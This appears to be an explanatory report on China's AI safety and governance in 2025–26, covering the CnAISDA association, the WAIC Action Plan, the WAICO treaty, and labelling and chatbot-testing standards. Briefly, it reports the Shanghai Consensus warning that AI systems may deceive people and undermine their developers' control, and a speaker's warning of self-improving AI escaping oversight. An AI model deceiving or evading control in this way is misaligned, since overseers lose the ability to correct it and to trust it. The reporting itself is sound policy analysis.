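# China's AI safety and governance moves in 2025

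## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and how did it come about?

In February 2025 leading Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international AI organisation. Chinese regulators also introduced domestic labelling rules for AI-generated content and a batch of safety standards that year.

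The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and official texts often don't specify which. An official worried about AI *anquan* may be thinking of a system that escapes human control, or of a chatbot that discusses forbidden political topics. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear, as in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024).

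China's early AI rules mostly regulated speech. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Providers had to run anquan (safety or security) evaluations, mainly to keep out politically sensitive material, which is known as content security. The CAC shares responsibility for AI policy with the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

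Broader worries first appeared in policy in 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. President Xi Jinping repeated this call in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Weeks later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China signed a declaration on the potentially catastrophic risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration was not binding, and Sheehan points out that Beijing had another reason to sign, since it feared exclusion from international rule-making. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The clause appears beside food safety and biosecurity, well away from the passage on generated content, so the leadership probably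 had large-scale public dangers in mind. The party's official explanation, though, was about jobs, privacy and international norms.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that shook financial markets. DeepSeek's chief executive soon met Xi and Premier Li Qiang. China had a competitive AI industry to protect, and its leaders wanted AI adopted quickly across the economy.

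### From rumour to Paris

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce AI risks, which in some countries include catastrophic ones. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 an international network of these institutes met in San Francisco with ten founding members. China, which had no such institute at the time, was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, records the guesses made at the time about China's absence: bureaucratic friction in Beijing, the organisers' wish to work only with like-minded partners, or Chinese fear of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

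Several people in China were already trying to set up a national AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It traces the first public enthusiasm to the June 2024 annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Several Chinese panellists there warmed to the idea of a national institute after remarks by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The Third Plenum's call a month later encouraged them further.

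Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then scrambled to set up institutes with suitable names, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and went on to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves as the capital's safety institute. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that September with yet another name, the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He presented this body as the rough equivalent of a safety institute, but months then passed without an announcement.

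The slide's wording is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took. But neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor its Shanghai rival was on the list of members the founders published. Zeng joined as an expert instead, and the Academy of Sciences institute where he is a professor became a founding member.

The association first became public through an unfinished website, which DigiChina found days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The site was only in English, had dead links and listed no director. On 10 February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a forum in Paris that China now had an equivalent of other countries' safety institutes. The association formally launched the next day at an official side event, where more than 150 people registered on site. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who chaired the event, presented the association as China's representative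 in dealings with safety institutes around the world.

The programme focused more on development than on safety. Speakers covered AI in farming, industry and medicine, and the course of Chinese legislation. According to the organisers' write-up, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the only speakers who dwelt on losing control of advanced systems were two visitors, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank.

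### Who is in it

Eight institutions founded the association. Three are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three are state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI models and helps write standards, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

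Unlike the other members, CCID has little record in AI safety. It mainly serves industry, including as lead coordinator of more than twenty bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to do the secretarial work, or to speak for industrial growth among members who care more about risk.

The association is centred on Tsinghua University. Its address and telephone number are there, and so are three of the four people who did most to establish it. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, gave it scientific standing. Yao also leads the Qi Zhi Institute, which co-organised the launch, and helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee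 that wrote the 2021 ethical norms, provided the link to policy. Fu Ying advocated for the association publicly, in speeches and a newspaper article, though her name does not appear on its website. The fourth, Zeng, brought experience of the United Nations, as a member of its advisory body on AI and a speaker before the Security Council.

All four had standing in Beijing and long-established contacts abroad before the association existed, and it gave them a shared title to use when they travelled.

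### The founding initiative

At the launch the association circulated a document with six proposals, addressed to governments, companies, scientists and other safety institutes:

1. A global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the main forum and the safety institutes active alongside it. Its purpose would be to keep the world informed about the most advanced systems and able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous ones.
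2. Joint action against disinformation, and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Scientific agreement on risks and on red lines, with "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and more spending on safety research.
4. More sharing of information about safety standards, regulation and research among laboratories, companies and governments.
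5. International research networks and expert panels to identify and assess AI risks, with an exchange of technical tools.
6. Help for developing countries from the leading AI powers, in infrastructure, training and shared platforms for safety testing.

Much of this is ordinary Chinese diplomatic language, but the third proposal is not. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control, so CnAISDA's founders were returning to a subject that newer institutes had dropped. The English version is slightly firmer than the Chinese, in which the founders ask for early warning (预警) of such systems but don't mention "thresholds". A developer can be shown to have crossed a threshold, whereas a general call for early warning doesn't commit anyone to measuring anything. Neither version includes a figure or a date.

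The first proposal is also hard to reconcile with what Fu Ying argued in Paris that same week. She defended open-source AI, the field in which Chinese companies are strongest, against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears that bad actors will misuse it. She argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models is more worrying. She may be right, but once anyone can download a model, nobody can reliably stop its spread, and the first proposal calls for the ability to do so.

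### Beside the British institute

The founders called CnAISDA China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, but its mandate is much narrower than that of the British one. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began with £50 million a year and employs more than 100 full-time staff, who test advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, do their own research and deal with foreign counterparts. CnAISDA took on mainly the work with foreign counterparts. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and four months later they reported no change in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CnAISDA also still had no Chinese-language website, which fits its focus on foreign counterparts.

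CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory all run evaluations, some for content the government dislikes and some for risks that would also interest British testers, such as whether a model will help a user make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge from outside. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, rated the Shanghai laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but saw little public evidence that it could legally demand a company's model before release or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models. The CAC, the agency that does require Chinese developers to carry out evaluations, is not a member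 of CnAISDA.

### Why a network, and whose

When people in Paris asked why China had not founded an institute, Fu Ying said that many departments, research bodies and companies in China already worked on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part. Her remarks are in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Tsinghua centre she leads.

Singer and colleagues say more bluntly that a network spared the government from picking a winner. That explanation fits the events of 2024 better. Several institutions had bid for the role, and Sheehan had warned that August that parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI and that creating any new body would take a great deal of bargaining. A coalition could include most of the competitors without taking powers from any ministry. It also put no new duties on developers at a time when the leadership wanted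 them to move fast. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among existing institutions. The drawback is that no single member is accountable for the result.

The name shows some of the same balancing. The English version puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese reverses the order. The English also uses "association" for the Chinese 网络, "network", though Fu Ying herself said "network" in English. Singer and colleagues suspect the order was chosen to suit each audience, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They add that "association" may be meant to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes, which China had not joined. Their reading has some merit, because the balance of security and development is one of Xi's favourite themes and Chinese officials choose the order of such words with care. Haste probably played a part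 too, since Tsinghua's English report of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph.

It took longer to confirm that the government backed the association. Fu Ying and the Tsinghua organisers both claimed government backing in February. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, noted in *AI Safety in China #19*, its newsletter for the first quarter of 2025, that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible in June and guessed that the NDRC might be the sponsor. In July, Huo Fupeng, who heads an NDRC centre for innovation, said at a session the association hosted during the World AI Conference that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference identifies this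 as the first public confirmation from an official. His statement established that the state approved of the association, but not whether the state funds it or which ministry, if any, it reports to.

### China at the Paris summit

A much larger Chinese effort in Paris overshadowed the launch. Beijing had sent a vice minister of science to Bletchley in 2023, but to Paris it sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, as Xi's special representative. Zhang spoke of developing AI for good and sharing its benefits, and invited the world's developers to a conference in Shanghai. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), does not mention the new association, although Chinese state media covered its launch widely elsewhere.

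Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that China and 57 other countries signed the summit's closing statement. The United States and Britain refused. The statement was mainly about development and contained none of the specific safety undertakings of the earlier summits, so neither signing nor refusing it amounted to a vote on safety. Even so, the US government was losing interest in safety and in its own institute just as China had finally created a counterpart. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the US institute's founding director resigned soon after the change of president.

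In March 2025 the US Commerce Department made contact even harder by putting BAAI on its Entity List. American organisations may not trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it, and bodies are usually listed for links to a foreign military. Talking to BAAI remains legal, but when the subject is technical, such as model testing, it is not always clear what counts as transferring technology, so cautious American laboratories will tend to stay away. The listing covers only BAAI, not the association, but BAAI is the member that hosted the June 2024 discussion where the idea of a Chinese institute first won open support. Other countries had more freedom to engage. Singapore had already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations.

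### What it has done since

CnAISDA was still active in 2026 and still appeared to be a convenor. On 18 July, during that year's World AI Conference, it held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. These presentations were more technical than most of the talk at the Paris launch, but the research was the work of CnAISDA's members rather than the association itself.

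*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account of the evening by its host, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, ends by promising more research on evaluation, work on standards and closer ties with safety institutes abroad. It does not mention a staff, a budget or a signed agreement with any foreign institute. The latest direct evidence on the association's resources is therefore the October 2025 finding that it had no employees or money of its own. Foreigners attend its meetings, but this is much weaker cooperation than joint testing.

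Governments have used other channels. When British and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in 2025, the Chinese participants came from the NDRC, the CAC and the science and industry ministries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Yao and other scientists continue to meet Western colleagues through the International Dialogues, most recently in London in April 2026.

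Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the association would matter mostly through the influence it gave to the people and institutions inside it, and one piece of evidence supports this. In March 2026, a new working group on AI safety met for the first time under TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Both are listed as experts on CnAISDA's website. Membership may have helped them, though Zhou would have been an obvious candidate for chair anyway, as head of China's best-equipped testing laboratory.

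## What did China propose at the July 2025 World AI Conference, and what came of it?

The Chinese government sponsors the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly trade fair and political gathering in Shanghai. The 2025 conference ran from 26 to 28 July, and more than 800 companies took part. On the opening day, China presented a plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed a new international organisation.

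Premier Li Qiang announced the organisation. According to Reuters (2025), Li called global AI governance fragmented and wanted a framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. He didn't name the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but he warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he complained about scarce chips and limits on the exchange of talent. Li also offered to share Chinese experience and products with the developing countries of the Global South. On safety, he repeated that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI found little in the official summary that he hadn't already said at the 2024 conference.

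Three days earlier the White House had published its own AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which urged exporting American AI to allies and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. The contrast let Beijing present itself as the power that wanted to cooperate, although Chinese officials must have begun drafting their 13-point plan well before the American one was published.

### The Action Plan

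The Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mostly about growth. Under the first four points, governments, companies and researchers should seize AI's opportunities, innovate, apply AI across industry, and build the clean power, networks and data centres it needs. Points 5 to 8 cover open source, data, energy and water, and technical standards, in that order. Under point 9, public bodies should take the lead by using AI in health care, education and transport. Point 10 covers *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The last three are about who should take part: the United Nations, developing countries, and companies and think tanks alongside states.

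The English version of point 10 uses both "security" and "safety" where the Chinese uses *anquan* throughout. The paragraph covers both meanings, with the protection of personal data alongside research on making models interpretable.

On safety, the plan first calls for governments to study AI risks promptly and prepare specific measures against them. It also calls for them to sort systems by type and level of risk, set up a testing regime and build emergency response mechanisms. Such mechanisms normally settle in advance who declares an emergency, whom they call and what they may shut down, but the plan doesn't specify any of these or give an example of an AI emergency.

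The next provision is on sharing information about threats. Companies and agencies already do this in cybersecurity, passing on the details of an attack so that others can block it. In AI, it might mean that a laboratory that catches its model helping with a biological weapon warns other laboratories, including foreign ones. Concordia AI read the clause as a call for a global framework. That would be a lot to ask of rivals, because a useful warning reveals something about what a model can do and how someone got past its safeguards.

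The plan also proposes to "explore" a traceability system for AI services, so that investigators can trace misuse to its source. China was about to introduce part of such a system at home through its labelling rules for generated content. Tracing works best on services that companies run on their own servers. It is much less effective against someone who downloads a model and runs it privately, and the plan strongly encourages downloadable models.

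Point 5 partly addresses that problem. It calls for a cross-border open-source community and lower barriers to using the technology, but also for a compliance system and technical security guidelines for open-source communities. Only "non-sensitive" technical resources are to flow freely. Nobody defined "sensitive", but the word at least implies that some things may be too dangerous to publish. Fu Ying had been reluctant to accept that when she defended open source in Paris that February.

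Point 12 lists mutually recognised testing among the forms of help for developing countries. If two governments recognise each other's tests, a model that passes in one country need not repeat them in the other. This would save a lot of money for a country without its own testers. But the governments would first have to agree on what the tests are for, and the double meaning of *anquan* would make that difficult. Chinese evaluations cover political content as well as dangerous capabilities, so a foreign regulator would have to decide whether to accept the political part. The idea had made little progress a year later. Graylin and colleagues reported that participants in a session on cooperation at WAIC 2026 were still proposing mutual recognition and shared tests as steps governments could try without trusting each other.

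The plan makes the United Nations the "main channel" for international AI governance and leaves technical standards to existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also backs two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both now exist, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. This is the part of the plan that has most clearly been realized, but UN members had already committed to both mechanisms in 2024, so China can claim little credit beyond supporting them.

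For everything else, the plan names no body to do the work, sets no deadline and binds nobody. Its verbs are "promote", "explore" and "encourage". Concordia AI pointed out that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, so no ministry has to answer for the result. Beijing almost certainly approved of it, since the premier opened the conference and the foreign ministry publicised the plan, but that approval commits the government to little.

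More tellingly, the Action Plan omits both the red lines and the early warning that CnAISDA's founders had asked for in February. It refers to "unprecedented risks" and to keeping AI controllable, but doesn't specify what might go wrong.

### Warnings from the speakers

CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first main WAIC session with safety as an explicit theme. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state think tank CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Many Chinese professors had already talked about extreme risks, but Yu's warning carries more weight because CAICT tests models itself, so he can have them checked for this danger. An updated set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies was also released at the plenary.

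Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, spoke at the main forum. He had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of the most advanced systems. Zheng argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and might become impossible for people to predict or control. He added that a company or country that rushed AI into use might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. This was an uncomfortable warning for a government that wants AI adopted everywhere quickly, but it took up only one slide in a talk about other things, and it doesn't show what he had told the Politburo.

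Safety and governance had a more prominent place in the 2025 programme than in 2024, but the number of sessions on them barely changed, rising from 15 to 16 by Concordia AI's count.

The strongest language came from a meeting on the sidelines. From 22 to 25 July the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai and agreed on a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. The signatories warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and made three demands:

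1. Developers of frontier AI should provide assurance that their systems are safe.
2. The world should commit itself to red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, in a form that others can verify.
3. Funders should invest in research on AI that is safe by design, as opposed to AI that its makers patch afterwards.

Earlier statements in the series mostly described future dangers, but this one added that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. The signatories included Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio; Dan Hendrycks of the US-based Center for AI Safety; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun; and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying of CnAISDA. Concordia AI's chief executive also signed, so the organization's account of growing agreement among experts may not be impartial.

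People who advise the Chinese government signed their names to the red lines that the Action Plan lacked, in the same city and the same week. Officials met with some of the signatories. Hinton, apparently on his first trip to China, met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries of those meetings mention safety in general terms but no specific risks.

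### From proposal to treaty

The proposed organisation was barely defined at first. State media reported that it would "tentatively" have its headquarters in Shanghai and would pursue innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. More than 30 countries and international organisations attended a ministerial meeting during the conference, where Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited others to help design the organisation. Ma said that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

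At the UN Security Council in New York on 24 September, Ma called for human control of AI at all times and warned of autonomous weapons and of terrorists misusing the technology. The next day, also at the UN, he presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a complement to the new UN panel and dialogue.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same Security Council session that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. This rejection applied to the UN's own efforts as well as China's.

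Xi Jinping took up the proposal himself on 1 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He described an organisation that would bring countries together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but still gave no date or structure. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing were "stepping up preparations" in June 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced that it would join.

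On 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's WAIC, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

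The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members. The United States did not join, and Graylin and colleagues found no major Western democracy among the original 29. Many of the members are close partners of Beijing, but Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with independent foreign policies. Brazil sent its minister of public management, Esther Dweck, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

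China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first member to do so. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) was still talking about getting the organisation up and running. Sixteen months after Li's speech, WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a membership list, but it had not begun regular work.

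### What WAICO is for

*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch, gives the fullest official description of the organisation's planned work. The priority is capacity building through training, technical cooperation and joint research that give developing countries access to AI. Second, the organisation is to match countries that have AI products with countries that want them, including through shared open-source projects. Third, it is to support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

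The agreement also has provisions on structure, decision-making and membership, which Sun and Zhou mention without describing the organs or the voting rules. Neither they nor the foreign ministry explained who will pay for the organisation, or how many ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. Funding matters because if China hosts WAICO and also covers most of its costs, a small member will find it hard to push the organisation in a direction China opposes.

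Safety is among the stated aims, but little of the planned work appears to address it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" as an objective. The functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. Nothing in these descriptions provides for testing models, investigating accidents or setting limits on dangerous systems. Sun and Zhou also reassure wavering governments that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

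That promise probably helped to get 38 signatures, and it makes WAICO unlikely to enforce a red line. Its work on standards could still address safety if members wanted common tests for dangerous capabilities. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues, unprompted, about the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they had in mind a link to the UN rather than a task for WAICO.

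### A voice for the South, or a market for China?

Xi told WAIC 2026 that China founded WAICO to answer the call of the Global South. The argument is that a handful of rich countries and companies make the decisions about AI while most of humanity has no say. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is falling behind the technology. Guterres lent the case some outside support in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), where he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative and insists that every nation needs a seat at the table.

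There is independent evidence that WAICO offers what many governments want. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its Geneva dialogue. Graylin and colleagues report that most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity building first. Guterres is also seeking a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power, which is close to WAICO's programme.

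Critics see the same programme as a sales network. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the trade press, describes it as a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises the Chinese business outlet Caixin, presents WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. On this view, China wants to set standards and create dependence on its technology before the UN produces anything binding. Such dependence is plausible because engineers who train on Chinese systems will tend to keep using them, and a country that adopts Chinese technical standards will find Chinese products easier to buy.

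Xi's pledges at the conference fit both accounts. He promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, open cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries. Mazu's flood warnings can save lives, but the system also puts Chinese AI inside foreign governments' emergency services, where it may be difficult to replace.

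Graylin and colleagues conclude that the suspicious reading is right about China's intentions, but the friendlier one is right about what WAICO will do. They recommend that Western governments take part as observers, join the technical work on evaluation and try to connect WAICO's programmes with the UN fund. This seems sensible, since a boycott would leave the standards to China without stopping the organisation. Their prediction about WAICO is weaker, because it rests on announced plans and WAICO had not yet run a programme that anyone could examine.

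The American objection to centralised control, which Kratsios voiced, doesn't apply well to WAICO, because the organisation promises its members no unnecessary constraints and so has very little control over them. Washington has a more direct reason to dislike WAICO. Its Action Plan treats the spread of American AI abroad as part of the contest with China, and WAICO gives Chinese companies an organised way to reach many of the same customers.

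## What did China's 2025 labelling rules and safety standards require?

In 2025 China placed several constraints on its own companies, the strictest of which concern labels on AI-generated content. On 14 March 2025 the CAC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator released the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

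The agencies were mainly worried about deception. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, describes some incidents behind the rules. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. A few months earlier, fake videos in the voice of Lei Jun, who runs the phone maker Xiaomi, had drawn more than 120 million views. In some, "Lei" complained about traffic jams and swore.

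### Visible and hidden labels

The Measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives in English, require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. Where it goes depends on the medium:

- **Text:** a written notice or common symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or a prominent notice beside the text.
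- **Audio:** a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at any of the same points, or a prominent notice on the screen.
- **Images:** a prominent mark in a suitable place.
- **Video:** a prominent mark on the opening frame and around the player, with further marks optional.
- **Virtual scenes:** a prominent mark on the opening screen, again with more optional.

This duty covers services whose output could confuse or mislead the public, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, gives chatbots as an example. If users can download, copy or export the content, the file must carry the visible label too. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the mandatory standard adds requirements for the label's format, colour and clarity, and includes pictures of correct labels.

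An implicit label is stored in the metadata in a file's header. It marks the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. An investigator could use the number to trace a file to the company that produced it, and perhaps to the user through the company's records. The standard also reserves fields for security information, such as whether the label is intact and whether the content still matches it.

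Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the old header. A digital watermark is harder to remove because it alters the picture or sound itself, but the Measures only encourage watermarks. The CAC explained that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The agencies settled for a cheap system that most companies could run, even though a determined forger can defeat it.

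### What the platforms must do

Social media companies and other platforms have to check the files that people upload. The warning they show depends on how good the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither of these, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

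In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a content number into the metadata. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a picture of a flooded street. The chatbot's operator puts a visible "AI-generated" mark on the picture and writes the hidden label into the file's metadata. The user then downloads the file and posts it on a social platform. The user is supposed to declare that AI made the picture, but even if they don't, the platform would find out by reading the metadata. The platform then puts a notice next to the post saying the picture is AI-generated.

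If the user posts a screenshot instead, the hidden label is lost. If the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, the post will get the "may be" notice. If the user doesn't declare it, the visible mark on the picture still gives the platform grounds for the "suspected" notice. But if the user has also cropped out the mark, the platform has only its detection software to rely on, and viewers may get no warning.

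The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to offer tools for doing so. They set no penalties and leave violations to existing laws. As an exception, a provider may give a user a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must keep a record of who received the copy for at least six months, and the user must declare and label the content before publishing it. Because the exception mentions only visible labels, the provider must still include the hidden one.

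### Compliance and enforcement

Large companies had the necessary features ready when the rules took effect. According to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), Zhipu AI's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to any text users copied. SenseTime tagged its digital humans and gave its business partners tools to add labels. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, told creators to declare their use of AI and said it would detect and tag material from those who didn't. The lifestyle app Xiaohongshu also reserved the right to add labels itself. These are the companies' own measures from the first days of the rules, so they provide little evidence of how much unlabelled content gets through. A lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs thought the outcome would depend on whether platforms and regulators had reliable tools to recognise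 synthetic content.

The CAC began pressing companies before the deadline. In February 2025 it made AI labelling one of the priorities of its yearly internet clean-up, and in April it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. Police could already punish people for what they spread, and in March 2025 they detained a man surnamed Xu for eight days for using an AI app to invent a story about a celebrity's gambling losses. Providers must also submit their labelling materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. This lets officials check a company's system before millions of people use it, which is more efficient than chasing individual posts.

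### Tests for chatbots

A separate standard on the security of generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers how companies train and test their models, while the labelling rules cover the output. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the main requirements are that developers filter their training data and follow standard methods when people annotate it. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content the service generates and every language it supports, and update the bank at least monthly. Frequent updates make it harder to tune a model to known questions and let developers quickly add new forbidden topics to the tests.

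The standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against. The first are violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity and national security, which is why critics regard the standard as a tool of political control. Some of the other risks resemble those in international standards. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 helped draft the standard.

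The CAC enforces the standard through licensing. Before a company can legally launch a chatbot for the public, it must file its model with the CAC, which requires meeting the CAC's standards. A developer that fails the tests therefore risks losing access to the Chinese market, a much more serious threat than a fine.

### Framework 2.0

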